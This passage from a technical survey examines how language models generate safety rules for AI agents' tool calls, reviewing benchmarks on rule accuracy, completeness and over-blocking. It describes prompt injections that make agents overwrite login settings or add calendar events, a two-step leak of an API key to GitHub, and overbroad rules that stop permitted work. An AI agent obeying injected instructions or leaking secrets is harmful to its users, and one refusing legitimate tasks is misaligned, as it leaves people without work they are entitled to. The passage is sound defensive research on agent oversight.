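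A formal verifier can replace the tests as a filter. In *Beyond Basic Specifications?*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) study systems in which a model writes specifications for C programs and a verifier tries to prove them. When a proof fails, the system either deletes the faulty specifications or asks the model to revise them. A proof must cover every input, so the verifier would reject a condition like "the file size is more than 0" even if no test had used an empty file. But if the model may also write axioms, the verifier accepts them without proof, and Chen and colleagues warn that a bad axiom can invalidate the whole verification.

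### When the documentation already contains the rule

Models score higher when the text they read contains the rule. In *Generating executable oracles to check conformance of client code to requirements*, Jiang, Zhu and Khurshid (2024) gave GPT-4 the official documentation for five basic Java types, including strings and lists, and asked it to write a check for every documented property. For example, the documentation requires equality to be symmetric, so GPT-4 had to write code to check that if x equals y, then y equals x.

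The documentation contained 390 properties of ordinary behaviour. GPT-4 wrote checks for 352 of them, and 338 of those checks were correct. Jiang and colleagues report this as 96.0% precision and 90.3% recall, but their recall counts a property as covered even if its check is wrong. GPT-4 wrote correct checks for 86.7% of the properties. It did better on exceptions, the errors that a method should raise in certain situations, with correct checks for 175 of 182.

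These are good results for a 2024 model, but the conditions were unusually favourable. Java's core documentation is detailed and well maintained, and GPT-4's training data must have included a lot of code that uses these types. The prompt also included a worked example of an equality check.

A check can look right but be too weak. Jiang and colleagues show such a check for the method that removes the first occurrence of an element from a list. According to its comment, the check tests whether the method removes that element correctly. The code tests only that the list gets shorter by one if it contained the element, and that the method reports whether it found the element. A faulty method that removed a different element would pass, and a reviewer who read only the comment would probably miss the problem. In Prasetya and colleagues' terms, the check is a partial postcondition.

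Accurately translated rules may still catch few faults. Arvan and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Endres and others in which models turned method documentation into postconditions. Those postconditions would have detected 64 of 525 bugs in Defects4J, or about 12%.

### Why test runs can't select safety rules

Filtering safety rules the way Oca filters behavioural ones can keep rules that are too strict. Suppose Ana records her agent's work for a month, asks a model for rules, and keeps every rule that no recorded call has broken. If the agent edited only her blog that month, she would keep the rule "write only inside `/home/ana/site/blog`", which would cause a false block the next time she wanted the agent to change the home page. This is the same error as Daikon's claim about null elements.

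The filter can also make the opposite error and discard a safety rule that should be kept, because the agent broke it. If a prompt injection made the agent overwrite Ana's login settings during that month, the filter would discard "write only inside `/home/ana/site`", even though she needs that rule. This error doesn't arise in Daikon's task, because an invariant that describes what software does is false if any run violates it.

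Ana could fix both errors by marking each recorded call as acceptable or not. An acceptable change to the home page would then refute the rule about the blog, and the unacceptable write would support the rule about the site. But her marks would supply the information about what to forbid, since the recordings are unchanged. Her marks also cover only what the agent has already done, so they can't show whether she would object to something new.

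SATORI's precision of 81.2% is therefore a poor guide to how many proposed prohibitions will be right. It was measured on questions such as whether a field contains a date, whose answers don't depend on who is using the service. The studies are better evidence of how models use a description. Models usually find a condition that the text states or strongly suggests, but they often miss one that can be seen only in the code or the runs.

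A user can test the factual claims behind a safety rule by running the software. The stated reason for limiting Ana's agent to her project directory was that a write replaces the old file. She can check this by writing twice to a disposable file. If the first text survives, the reason is wrong, and she may decide that a looser rule is enough. She can also try a path outside the allowed directories to see whether the server refuses it.

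## Accuracy of generated prohibitions

Running a tool can't show which of its uses an agent should avoid, so to judge a generated prohibition, someone has to compare the calls it blocks with the calls that the tool's owner would want it to block. A rule can fail this comparison in four ways:

| Error | Example for Ana's website | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Too broad | Never overwrite an existing file | The agent can't update the home page |
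| Too narrow | Never write to `/home/ana/.ssh/config` | The agent can still change `/home/ana/.ssh/authorized_keys`, which controls who can log in |
| Reversed | Never write inside `/home/ana/site` | The agent can write anywhere except where Ana wants it to |
| Impossible to satisfy | Never write until you have saved a backup, when `write_file` is the only tool that can save one | Saving the backup is itself a write, so the agent can never write anything |

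A rule is too narrow if it allows the hazard it is meant to prevent, but it doesn't have to stop every other dangerous call. A rule can be both too broad and too narrow. For example, a ban on paths containing `ssh` would block a page called `ssh-guide.html` but allow changes to `.bashrc`, which runs commands whenever the user opens a terminal.

Ana would notice a reversed or impossible rule the first time she used the agent, and would probably soon notice one that is too broad. A rule that is too narrow can go unnoticed until something bad happens.

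Vatsa, Patel and Eiers (2025), in *Synthesizing Access Control Policies using Large Language Models*, made this kind of comparison exact for access policies on Amazon's cloud. They convert a generated policy G and the intended policy I into logical formulas, then use a solver to look for two kinds of request:

- G ∧ ¬I: requests that the generated policy allows but the intended one refuses
- ¬G ∧ I: requests that the generated policy refuses but the intended one allows

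If the solver finds only requests that the generated policy allows and the intended policy denies (G ∧ ¬I), the generated restrictions are too narrow. If it finds only requests that the generated policy denies and the intended policy allows (¬G ∧ I), they are too broad. A software engineer wrote loose English descriptions of 47 existing policies, and GPT-4 wrote a new policy from each description. In most cases, the solver found both kinds of request. GPT-4 did much better when the engineer restated the policies in a structured notation. GPT-4 is now a very old model, but Vatsa and colleagues attribute the errors to imprecise descriptions, which would cause problems for newer models too.

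### Rules for known hazards

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AGENTSPEC*, tested whether a model could write prohibitions for three kinds of agent: one that runs code, one that controls a household robot (an "embodied" agent), and one that drives a car. Their rules have three main parts: an event that triggers the rule, a condition to check, and a response. This rule, written by hand, prevents the robot from pouring liquid onto things like laptops:

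```
rule @stop_pouring_damage
trigger
    pour
check
    !is_into_wettable_object
enforce
    stop
end
```

The exclamation mark means "not". `is_into_wettable_object` is a function with a list of things that can safely get wet, such as houseplants.

In the test, OpenAI's o1 had to write both the rules and the functions. Its prompt described the agent and its tools and included three sample rules. It also included the safety requirements, so o1 didn't have to work out what could go wrong. For the code and household agents, the prompt also contained a tenth of the dataset's risky cases, and the researchers tested the rules on the rest.

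| Agent | Requirements given to o1 | Risky examples in the prompt | Risky cases caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Descriptions of 25 risks | 75 | 87.26% of 675 |
| Household robot | 10 safety guidelines | 25 | 95.56% of 225 |
| Car | 6 requirements, mostly traffic laws | None | 5 of 8 |

Wang and colleagues report 95.56% precision and 70.96% recall for the household robot, but these labels are confusing. They describe the 95.56% (215 of the 225 test cases) as the share of risky cases that the rules caught, which is normally called recall. They calculated the 70.96% using safe versions of the tasks and say it shows that the rules missed some hazards, but rules that caught 95.56% of the risky cases can't have missed 29% of them.

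The precision and recall labels may be swapped. If the rules blocked 215 risky tasks and 88 safe ones, then 215 of their 303 blocks were correct, which matches the reported 70.96%. The match could be a coincidence, but a swap would also explain why the calculation needed safe tasks, since recall depends only on risky ones. If the labels are swapped, the rules caught nearly all the hazards, but about three in ten of their blocks stopped safe tasks.

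One cause of false blocks was a rule that banned pouring altogether, which would stop the robot from watering a plant. This rule came from o1, which had been given a guideline to prevent "unsafe results" from pouring liquids. The code test used only risky cases, so its score of 87.26% doesn't reflect false blocks.

Other rules were too narrow. When the examples mentioned particular configuration files in `/etc`, o1 sometimes wrote a rule that protected only those files. A rule meant to keep unsuitable objects off a hot stove did not cover a kettle full of wine. One driving rule limited the car's speed in fog or rain, but only in the fast lane.

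The driving successes included a crude rule from o1 that avoided collisions by making the car stop suddenly whenever it detected an obstacle within five metres. The hand-written rule instead adjusted the distances for following, yielding and overtaking. With hand-written rules, the car complied with the law in all eight driving scenarios. Hand-written rules also stopped every hazardous household task, while the share of safe tasks that the robot completed fell only from 58.62% to 54.26%.

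*AIR* (Xiao, Sun and Chen, 2026) reports a similar test with GPT-5. Its rules check for harm after each action instead of blocking the action beforehand. Each rule contains a condition in plain English, such as "a sensitive file has been copied into an unprotected directory", and instructions for limiting the damage. The agent's own model decides whether the condition is true. After an incident, the system writes another rule to block similar plans in future.

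GPT-5 wrote its rules from a description of the agent and its tools, three sample rules, and examples of risky tasks from the datasets used in the test. Nobody corrected the rules. The table compares them with the researchers' rules, counting only tasks in which the agent caused an incident. The researchers tested the two sets in separate trials, so the number of incidents differs.

| Agent | Incidents detected by hand-written rules | Incidents detected by GPT-5's rules |
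|---|---|---|
| Code | 542 of 567 (95.6%) | 471 of 557 (84.6%) |
| Household robot | 143 of 143 (100%) | 143 of 149 (96.0%) |
| Computer use | 44 of 47 (93.6%) | 39 of 44 (88.6%) |

Xiao and colleagues found that some of GPT-5's rules were too specific to one example, while others were too abstract. A rule against putting a metal fork in the microwave doesn't cover other dangerous objects. A rule that applies whenever the microwave "may cause a fire hazard" is hard to interpret and raises more false alarms. GPT-5 also wrote repair instructions that the agent couldn't carry out, such as restoring a deleted file.

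The hand-written rules raised no false alarms on 50 safe household tasks and 35 safe browser tasks. The household tasks were a demanding test because they closely resembled the risky ones, with a potato in the microwave instead of a fork. The check did not include GPT-5's more abstract rules, so it doesn't show how often they would interrupt safe work.

Both experiments measure how well a model turns a known hazard into a rule. The examples also made the test easier, especially for code. Xiao and colleagues note that the code tasks within each risk category are very similar, so one rule often covers a whole category. GPT-5 received 25 examples and wrote 25 rules for 25 categories. A developer with a new tool would not usually have such a representative set of examples.

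o1 did much worse in a study that required it to find the rules itself. For Kholkar and Ahuja (2025), in *Policy-as-Prompt*, security engineers listed the rules that two company applications needed, and models tried to extract them from design documents, prompts and other material. o1 found 53.3% of the rules for a human resources application and 19.4% of those for a security operations application. None of the other models found more than 17.8% for either. These rules concern what the applications may accept and produce, rather than tool calls, and all the models are now old. Still, o1's 95.56% in the household test probably owed a lot to the list of guidelines.

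### Rules that can't work

Some errors can be found using only the rule and the tool schemas. NOMOS, the system whose banking rules Yu and colleagues tested against prompt injection, checks for these errors automatically. NOMOS starts from a written policy, so its results are evidence about translating a policy into rules rather than inferring rules from schemas.

A NOMOS rule is a short record. This one comes from an airline's policy:

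```yaml
type: FORBIDDEN
condition: cabin_is_basic_economy
tools: [update_reservation_flights]
source: "Basic economy flights cannot be modified."
```

A FORBIDDEN rule blocks the listed tools while the condition is true. The other type, PRECONDITION, blocks them until the condition becomes true. If the system doesn't know whether the condition is true, a FORBIDDEN rule lets the call through and a PRECONDITION rule blocks it. PRECONDITION is therefore the preferred type in NOMOS for policies about confirmation and authorisation.

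The model can only choose from 34 conditions that people prepare in advance, across three areas of customer service. For each condition, they write a program that evaluates it, and they list the tools that can change whether it blocks a call and the tool inputs it reads.

NOMOS builds the rules in four steps:

1. A program splits the policy into clauses.
2. A language model proposes rules for each clause, and repeats the whole process five times.
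3. A program checks every proposed rule against the tool schemas and the lists that come with the vocabulary. It repairs or rejects faulty rules, and then a majority vote across the five attempts removes proposals that appeared only once or twice.
4. A program saves the surviving rules with the policy sentences they came from.

Yu and colleagues applied this process to the airline and retail policies in τ²-bench, a benchmark for customer-service agents, using the small open model gemma-4-26B. One of its retail rules would have made the agent useless. The policy tells the agent to begin by authenticating the customer, using either an email address or a name and zip code. The model proposed blocking every tool until the agent had done this. Under that rule, a request to cancel an order would go as follows:

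1. The agent needs to identify the customer, so it calls `find_user_id_by_email`.
2. The agent hasn't authenticated the customer yet, so the rule blocks the call.
3. The agent tries `find_user_id_by_name_zip`, and the rule blocks that too.
4. No other tool can authenticate a customer, so the agent can never cancel the order or do anything else.

The rule is impossible to satisfy, even though its English version ("authenticate the customer before doing anything else") sounds sensible. NOMOS can repair it without understanding the policy. If T is the set of tools that the rule blocks, and E is the set of tools that can satisfy its condition, NOMOS replaces T with

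T \ E

This removes the two login tools from the rule and leaves ten others that still require authentication.

The same approach works for other defects. The table gives the number of proposed rules with each defect, out of 79 for the airline and 53 for the shop:

| Defect | Example | What the check does | Airline | Retail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rule blocks a tool that could satisfy it | Blocking the login tools until the customer has logged in | Removes those tools from the rule | 0 | 4 |
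| No tool could satisfy the rule | Requiring a login at the airline, which has no login tools | Rejects the rule | 5 | 0 |
| The condition reads an input that the tool doesn't have | Applying a condition about travel insurance to a tool for changing flights | Removes that tool from the rule | 8 | 1 |
| The rule requires confirmation just to read data | Asking the customer to approve a flight status lookup | Limits the rule to tools that change something | 5 | 0 |
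| The rule covers every tool, with no way to narrow it | Applying a rule about compensation to all tools | Rejects the rule | 11 | 2 |
| Total | | | 29 (37%) | 7 (13%) |

Another check looks for rules that contradict each other, for example by requiring an order to be both pending and delivered. None of the 132 proposed rules named a nonexistent tool. GPT-4o had invented tools in Chen and Cong's experiment, but all of gemma's mistakes concerned how to use real tools.

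The percentages count proposals from all five attempts, including many duplicates. After repairs, merging and the vote, 10 airline rules and 5 retail rules remained. To test the effect of the safeguards, Yu and colleagues generated a new set of proposals without the checks or the vote. In that set, 8 of the 14 airline rules and 3 of the 5 retail rules could never have worked properly.

The majority vote is a poor substitute for the checks because it removes only mistakes that vary between attempts. When Yu and colleagues kept the vote but turned off the check for rules that block their own solution, the vote did not remove the login rule.

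A condition that reads a missing input would permanently block the tool in the airline system, but would never block anything in the version of NOMOS for AgentDojo, the prompt injection benchmark. One condition in the AgentDojo version reads an input called `recipient`, but the email tool's input is called `recipients`. A rule that used this condition to prohibit emailing unknown recipients would look fine to most reviewers but never stop an email. NOMOS detects the mismatch by comparing the names, then substitutes a broader condition that also reads `recipients`.

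A stronger model still made some of these mistakes, but fewer. Yu and colleagues gave the airline policy to an unnamed frontier model, which proposed 91 rules. Six used a condition that read an input the tool didn't have. Another rule required authentication for all 14 airline tools, although none of them can authenticate anyone. It would have blocked every call the agent made, and NOMOS removed it only when loading the finished rules. One compilation is too little data to estimate an error rate for frontier models, but a single rule like this can stop an agent from working, and the check adds almost no overhead.

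The checks for impossible rules examine each rule separately, so they can miss conflicts between rules. Suppose one rule blocks `write_file` until the agent has listed the directory, and another blocks the listing tool until the agent has written a log entry with `write_file`. Each rule is reasonable alone, and neither blocks the tool that would satisfy it, but together they prevent the agent from using either tool. Yu and colleagues built such a pair, and NOMOS loaded it without reporting a problem.

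### Rules that work but forbid the wrong calls

A rule can pass every structural check and still misstate the policy. For example, the rule about basic economy flights uses a condition and a tool that both exist, and the tool has the input that the condition reads. But the airline lets basic economy passengers change cabin if they keep the same flights. The agent uses `update_reservation_flights` for both flight and cabin changes, so the rule also prohibits cabin changes that the policy allows.

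Yu and colleagues examined 15 calls that this rule would have blocked in otherwise successful conversations, all of them attempts to change only the cabin. At least 4 were clear false blocks. A model that reviewed the other 11 found other grounds for refusing them, such as how the agent had presented the price, but the rule would have blocked them for the wrong reason.

The researchers' hand-written reference rules contain the same mistake. On recorded calls, they also refused all 228 calls that the generated airline rules refused, including those refused wrongly. Agreement with an expert's rules is therefore weaker evidence of accuracy than it appears, because a person and a model can misread the same sentence in the same way.

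Other generated rules are too narrow. The retail policy requires the customer's confirmation before any change to the database. The generated rule covers six tools but leaves out `modify_user_address`, so the agent can change a customer's address without asking. In AgentDojo's travel tasks, a rule was meant to allow only calendar events that the user had requested, but its condition checked only whether the user had requested any change. When a user asked the agent to send an email, the rule let a prompt injection add an event to the calendar. In another attempt at the same policy, the model chose a condition that would have blocked the event, so the error was partly due to chance.

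Early versions of NOMOS, which let the model write rules more freely, had a problem with reversed rules. In one area, the model produced rules that blocked the case the policy permitted. Yu and colleagues then restricted the model to statements of the form "block when…", with a condition from the vocabulary. The program then classifies each rule as a prohibition or a precondition. They report that this removed the problem.

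The model can still choose the wrong condition, and this may have the same effect. A phone company's policy required the agent to check that a bill was overdue before sending a payment request. During development, NOMOS produced a rule that blocked payment requests while a bill was overdue, which is the only time the agent should send one. The rule passed all the structural checks, and Yu and colleagues found the error only by replaying past conversations. The same condition was correct for the `resume_line` tool, because the company doesn't want the agent to restore service to a customer with an overdue bill.

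### When someone has already written the rule

Many developers already write rules for coding agents in `CLAUDE.md` or `AGENTS.md` files. In these cases, a person has decided what the agent must do or avoid, and the model only has to express the rule in a form a program can enforce.

For *ActPlane*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) collected instruction files from 64 popular software projects and identified 607 rules that an operating system could enforce. An agent running on GPT-5.5 translated them all into ActPlane's rule language, at an average cost of less than three cents per rule. The compiler accepted every translation, although two needed a second attempt.

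One rule requires running the tests before committing. The translated rule for a Go project stops the agent from running `git commit` unless `go test` has passed since the last change to a Go file. The original instruction doesn't specify which command runs the tests or which edits make earlier results out of date. Zheng and colleagues found that 73.6% of the rules they collected that a program could check depended on information outside the rule, usually about the project. GPT-5.5 could read the project's files to find it.

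The compiler checks only the form of a rule, so Zheng and colleagues had two models cross-check the translations and people review 100 of them. In a separate experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 translated 38 of the written rules, and the researchers tested each translation on five traces, three that broke the original rule and two that followed it.

The translated rules detected 77.2% of the 114 violations, but they also caused false blocks in 18 of the 76 compliant traces (24%). Zheng and colleagues attribute 17 of those 18 errors to overly broad rules, and say that overly narrow rules missed violations. The test was deliberately hard, with some violations carried out inside scripts or behind harmless-looking commands and some compliant traces that closely resembled violations. The rate of false blocks would therefore probably be lower in everyday work.

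After Claude saw evidence of the violations it had missed, it revised the rules once, and detection on the same traces rose to 94.7%.

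## Dangerous behaviour that no proposed rule covers

Claude could revise its ActPlane rules because the researchers showed it the violations it had missed. But if nobody has thought of a danger, no test checks for it, so testing won't reveal that a rule is missing.

Nobody has a list of every danger, so tests can only support a weaker claim than full completeness. A set of rules is *complete relative to a hazard list* if every trace in which a listed hazard occurs breaks at least one of the rules. Let Bad(h) be the traces in which hazard h occurs, and Broken(r) the traces that break rule r. The rules r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on are complete relative to the list if, for every h on it,

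Bad(h) ⊆ Broken(r₁) ∪ Broken(r₂) ∪ Broken(r₃) ∪ …

Suppose Ana's list has the four hazards suggested earlier for `write_file`. Rules that keep the agent in the project directory and make it read a file before overwriting it deal with two of them. The other two are writing a script that another program later runs and copying private text into a page. If Ana adds rules that prevent those, her set is complete relative to the list, but the agent could still fill her disk with enormous files because that hazard isn't on the list.

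Tests of generated rules usually measure completeness only against a known set of unsafe behaviours. Chen and Cong, for example, suggest counting unsafe outcomes before and after applying AgentGuard's constraints, but this count covers only the unsafe workflows that the model has already found. Similarly, the share of risky household tasks caught by o1's AgentSpec rules covers only tasks from a fixed dataset.

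A written policy can serve as the list, but policies have gaps too. *interwhen* (Bhat, Ekbote and colleagues, 2026) used Claude Opus 4.7 to turn a phone company's policy from τ²-bench into checks on an agent. A person compared all 20 of the policy's rules with their formal versions and found no mismatches. With checks from the policy alone, an agent running on Qwen3-30B succeeded on 42.11% of the tasks. The researchers then studied traces from 10 practice tasks and added rules that the policy lacked, which raised success to 71.10%. For instance, the policy let a customer add at most 2 GB of data, while the benchmark required exactly 2 GB. The added rules concern correctness rather than safety, but even a perfect translation of the policy would have left them out.

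It is also hard to know when a list of failure patterns is long enough. *Catching One in Five* (2026) compares an automated check on a transaction agent with human review. In one batch of 100 rounds, the check flagged nothing, while reviewers confirmed 23 defects and added 7 patterns to their list. They added 14 more after the next batch, although several were regressions of earlier fixes and so may not have been there from the start. Any recall figure calculated after the first batch would have been based on a list at least 7 patterns too short.

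A model asked to look for missing rules is unlikely to find them all. *Two Truths and A Lie?* (2026) found an off-the-shelf model highly unreliable at spotting incomplete requirements, and requirements that are missing altogether are presumably harder to spot.

### Two permitted calls that leak a key

*Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* (Adam, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a leak observed with Claude Haiku 4.5. A developer asks the agent to set up a new project by copying a configuration file from an existing project, and later asks it to publish the new project on GitHub. The file contains an API key, a secret string that gives access to an outside service. One tool copies the file into the new project's folder, and another publishes the folder with the key in it.

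A model asked for safety rules one tool at a time could miss the danger of copying a file between a developer's own projects and then publishing the project that received it. Copying the file is harmless on its own, and publishing a project on request is a normal use of Git.

In a second version of the scenario, the file contains only a debugging setting, so it's fine to publish the folder. The agent can run the same `git push` command in both versions, so a rule that examines only the command must allow both or block both. This is the underdetermination argument applied to two histories instead of two owners.

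A rule for a single tool can still work if it checks the folder's contents, as in "never publish a folder that contains a secret key". A model might well propose this rule, since leaked keys are a well-known problem with Git. It is less likely to propose one for an unfamiliar pair of tools. Ravindran and Deochake give the example of a database query followed by an update to a GitHub project. Their policy allows each tool separately but blocks this sequence, because the update could send database records to an outside service. The check needs the trace because the records may pass through the agent's working text rather than a file, where a folder scan would miss them.

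Checks that look at each call in isolation can miss attacks spread across several calls. *Mind the GAP* (2026) acknowledges that its contracts have this limitation, and cites earlier work in which sequences of individually harmless calls achieved attackers' goals more than 90% of the time.

Adam and colleagues replayed the GitHub scenario with several protections. A fixed sandbox around the whole tool server allowed both the harmless version and the leak. Their own design, which analyses each tool's code in advance and applies a fresh policy to every call, blocked the leak and allowed the harmless version. It was the only one of four setups to give the right result in all three scenarios. However, the experiment assumed a source of correct policies, including the rule against sending the sensitive file over the network. It therefore shows that a system can enforce a rule about a combination,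 but it doesn't show that a model would have proposed that rule.

A model can't consider every combination of tool calls separately. An agent with 20 tools has 400 ordered pairs of calls and 8,000 sequences of three, before counting different arguments. If a model picks the sequences itself, it may leave out many unusual ones. In *Evaluating Implicit Regulatory Compliance in LLM Tool Invocation via Logic-Guided Synthesis*, Song, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5 mini for a diverse set of programs that use smart-home tools. Its 40 traces used 8 of the 10 safety-critical tools and 30.1% of the possible pairs of consecutive calls. A program that searched systematically used all 10 tools and 63.3% of the pairs.

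### Standing rules from tool descriptions

Bhat and colleagues also ran one of the few tests in which a model proposes standing rules mainly from tool descriptions. They gave the model a list of the tools in an environment and asked for rules that would hold for any reasonable task. The prompt also included examples of good rule sets and a list of ten common agent failures, such as calling a tool before obtaining complete information. The proposed rules could block a tool, require one call before another, require a tool in every task, or mark a tool's results as needing validation.

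The researchers tested the rules on Agent-SafetyBench, a collection of tasks that tempt agents into unsafe actions, with Qwen3-30B as the agent. For comparison, they also generated rules for each individual request:

| Rules | Safe behaviour | Helpfulness on tasks with a safe solution |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.75% | 98.24% |
| Standing rules | 58.34% | 95.38% |
| Standing rules and rules for each request | 72.31% | 89.26% |

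The standing rules reduced unsafe behaviour by only about a fifth, from 51.25% to 41.66%. (The text of *interwhen* gives a gain of 13.24 percentage points, but its tables give 9.59.) Adding rules for each request reduced unsafe behaviour by almost half, but lowered helpfulness more than the standing rules alone did.

Dangers that the model failed to think of account for only part of the remaining 41.66%. Some failures involve harmful text and no tool call, so no rule about tools could prevent them. The prompt also gave the model no way to limit a tool's arguments, which rules out an invariant like Ana's. It told the model to concentrate on tools whose descriptions contain warnings, such as "no validation", and not to block ordinary tools just because they delete or send things. A better prompt and a richer rule language might cover much more. Bhat and colleagues name completeness as a limitation,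 especially when a policy leaves rules implicit.

### Auditing a set of rules with SafeAudit

Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Who Tests the Testers?*, measured how often agents still behave unsafely when they have rules for every failure in an existing benchmark. Their system, SafeAudit, audits benchmarks, but the same procedure could audit rules that a model proposes from schemas.

To look for new dangers, SafeAudit first gives a model the tools' descriptions and some typical workflows, and has it propose 25 patterns of failure. Each pattern has a user's goal, a chain of calls, and a point where one step produces misleading information that a later step treats as valid. The prompt specifies some chains of three calls and some of four or five. A second prompt turns each pattern into 20 realistic requests, which gives 500 test cases for each environment, such as email or travel booking.

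In one example from the prompts, a user asks the agent to forward the quarterly accounts to "the billing head". The agent searches the contacts and finds an outside contractor and an employee. It picks the first result, the contractor, and sends them confidential documents. Every tool works correctly, and searching the contacts before sending looks like a precaution.

The rules come from the benchmark:

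1. For each existing test case, a model writes a rule that starts with "MUST" or "MUST NOT" and is specific enough to prevent the failure.
2. A program selects the rule that makes the agent safe in the most cases, then the rule that fixes the most remaining cases, and so on until none are left.
3. People remove redundant rules, leaving between 7 and 20 for each environment.

The result is, by construction, complete relative to the benchmark for the agent in question. SafeAudit then applies these rules to the new cases one after another by adding them to the agent's instructions. Whenever the agent handles a case safely, that case leaves the pool. The cases that are still unsafe after the last rule are *rule-resistant*, and they determine the main score:

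uncovered rate = rule-resistant cases / all generated cases

Chen and colleagues summarise the result as more than 20% across 3 benchmarks and 12 environments. This table gives the average over the four environments from each benchmark:

| Benchmark | GPT-4o-mini | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-SafetyBench | 60% | 59% | 20% |
| AgentHarm | 16% | 8% | 15% |
| ToolSafety | 60% | 22% | 22% |

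Uncovered rates in individual environments range from 5.6% to 78.0%. Chen and colleagues compared models on five Agent-SafetyBench environments, and newer models did better. GPT-5 had uncovered rates of 6.6% to 13.4%, while Qwen3-32B had rates of 27.8% to 46.4%.

A rule-resistant case doesn't always mean that a rule is missing. The rules are only text in the agent's instructions, so the agent may have ignored a suitable rule or failed to see that it applied. That probably explains much of the difference between GPT-5 and Qwen3. A runtime check that enforced the same rules might prevent some of these cases.

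Chen and colleagues also used a model to label each case by how the fault arises, where it occurs, and what distinguishes the right action from the wrong one. In most environments, more than half of the rule-resistant cases had a combination of labels not found in the benchmark. These cases are the best evidence of dangers that the rules don't address.

The uncovered rate also depends on how competent the agent is. An agent that can't finish a task may also fail to do the harmful part, so Llama's low rates may not mean it is safer. Llama completed only 56% to 72% of harmless tasks in four of the environments, compared with 84% to 92% for GPT-4o-mini. *Mind the GAP* found a similar effect. The share of runs without a forbidden call ranged from 21% to 80% across six models, but only from 11% to 24% among runs in which the model called any tool.

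The prompt for new patterns instructs the model to discard any that a simple rule would block. The uncovered rate is therefore based on deliberately difficult cases, and an agent in everyday use would probably encounter fewer of them. The instruction also complicates the comparison with asking a model directly for failure modes, which produced an average uncovered rate of 23% with GPT-4o-mini as the agent, against 45% for SafeAudit. Thinking through workflows probably helps, but some of the difference may arise because the direct prompt did not ask for cases that simple rules would miss.

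Other features of the measure make the rules look better than they are. The denominator includes cases that the agent would have handled safely without any rules. If 300 of 500 cases are unsafe without rules and 100 remain unsafe with them, the uncovered rate is 20%, but the rules have missed a third of the dangerous cases. Repeated testing can also remove a case from the uncovered count by luck, because one safe attempt is enough. If an agent behaves unsafely in 90% of its attempts at a case and the rules make no difference, it has only a 28% chance of behaving unsafely 12 times in a row.

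The uncovered rate rose as SafeAudit generated more cases, then levelled off in the two environments where Chen and colleagues tested this. They take the curve as a sign of increasingly broad coverage, though they accept that complete coverage is impossible. But the rate can level off while new dangers keep appearing. For example, if half the cases in every new batch are rule-resistant, the rate stays at 50% even if each batch contains different dangers.

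### Requirements that nobody states

An agent wouldn't need a rule for every danger if it could work out the unstated requirements of each task. Song and colleagues used LogiSafetyBench to test whether models can do this. In each of its 240 tasks, a model writes a program that calls tools for banking, remote healthcare or a smart home. The prompt includes the tool schemas and the text of a relevant regulation, but the user's request omits the safety steps. For example, if the correct sequence is to create a user, verify them and grant them access, the request mentions only creating the user and granting access.

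A program checks the resulting trace against two kinds of formula:

¬((¬P₁) U P₂)

□(P₁ → ◇P₂)

The first formula forbids a sensitive action P₂ until a check P₁ has taken place (U means "until"). The second requires every P₁ to be followed at some point by P₂. GPT-5 mini drafted these formulas from the regulations and tool definitions, and the researchers accepted 73.9% of them. This figure measures precision for rules extracted from written regulations, not for rules inferred from schemas. The formulas cover only the order of calls, so they can't express a limit on the size of a bank transfer.

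Models did worse when the request gave only the desired outcome than when it listed the main steps. In the smart-home tasks, the share of GPT-5's programs that completed the task and obeyed all the rules fell from 75% to 28%. GPT-5 was given the regulation both times, so lack of access to the rules can't explain the drop. Ordinary planning mistakes may explain some of it, since programs that didn't complete the task also counted as failures.

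*SPOC* (Kim, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) tested models as planners for a simulated household robot. It has only 25 tasks, five for each of five hazards: fire, fluid, injury, object damage and pollution. Typical constraints require the robot to turn off a tap within three steps of turning it on, or to clean a bowl before putting an apple in it. The planner either receives these constraints with the task or has to infer them.

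OpenAI's o4-mini completed 28% of the tasks safely with the constraints stated and 1.33% without them. GPT-5 mini's rate fell from 24% to zero. Changing how GPT-5 mini planned raised its rates only to 29.33% with the constraints and 2.67% without them. Most attempts failed even with the constraints stated, so the tasks are hard for reasons unrelated to inferring rules. Some limits are also impossible to infer exactly. For example, a planner might infer that it should turn off the tap soon, but not that the limit is three steps.

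*Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) tests whether agents meet hidden requirements, all of which they can discover by exploring. In one example, a user asks an agent to delete old documents to free up space, and the agent should spare active projects and files without backups. The best of 16 models, GPT-5.2 Pro, met every requirement in 48.3% of 205 scenarios. That rate probably understates how well models do in ordinary use, because the researchers kept only scenarios that at least one leading model had failed. Agents could also ask the user about unclear limits, but *AM-Bench* (2026) found that they seldom do.

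These tests measure whether models obey unstated constraints while they work, which is a different but related skill to proposing rules. A model that proposes rules has no task to finish and can consider each tool at length, so it might list "clean the bowl first" but omit that step when planning a task. A model may also act cautiously in a particular situation even if it would not have proposed the general rule beforehand. A direct test would ask the same models for rules before showing them any tasks, then compare those rules with the benchmark's constraints.

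### Estimating how many rules are missing

The overlap between two lists of rules gives a rough estimate of how many rules are on neither. Ecologists use this method, called *capture-recapture*, to estimate animal populations. For example, they mark and release some fish, then check what share of a second catch is marked. *Apodex Discovery* (2026) uses the same idea in a task where AI agents must estimate how many unique documents a collection of sources holds.

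Suppose two models propose rules for Ana's tools, and a reviewer removes the wrong ones. Model A has 20 valid rules left, model B has 18, and 12 appear on both lists. Model A found 12 of B's 18 rules, or two-thirds. If A also found two-thirds of all the needed rules, its 20 rules imply a total of 30:

estimated total = (20 × 18) / 12 = 30

Together the models found 20 + 18 − 12 = 26 different rules, which leaves an estimated 4 that neither found.

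The reviewer has to recognise when two rules mean the same thing, such as "never write outside the project" and "keep every write in the project directory". If the reviewer missed three such matches, the overlap would fall to 9, the estimated total would rise to 40, and 11 rules would appear to be missing.

The more serious problem is that the calculation assumes the models find rules independently, so that a rule A finds is no more likely than any other to be on B's list. Models have often been trained on similar text, so they tend to find the same obvious rules and miss the same obscure ones. Suppose Ana needs 50 rules, and neither model would ever propose 20 of them. The models could still find 20 and 18 of the other 30, with 12 in common. The estimate would again be 4 missing rules, but the true number would be 24.

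More generally, let N be the true number of rules, a and b the shares that the two models find, and c the covariance between their successes, which is positive if they tend to find the same rules. The expected overlap is N(ab + c), so the estimated total is roughly

N × ab / (ab + c)

This is below N whenever c is positive. In the example, a is 0.40, b is 0.36 and c is 0.096, so an N of 50 gives 30.

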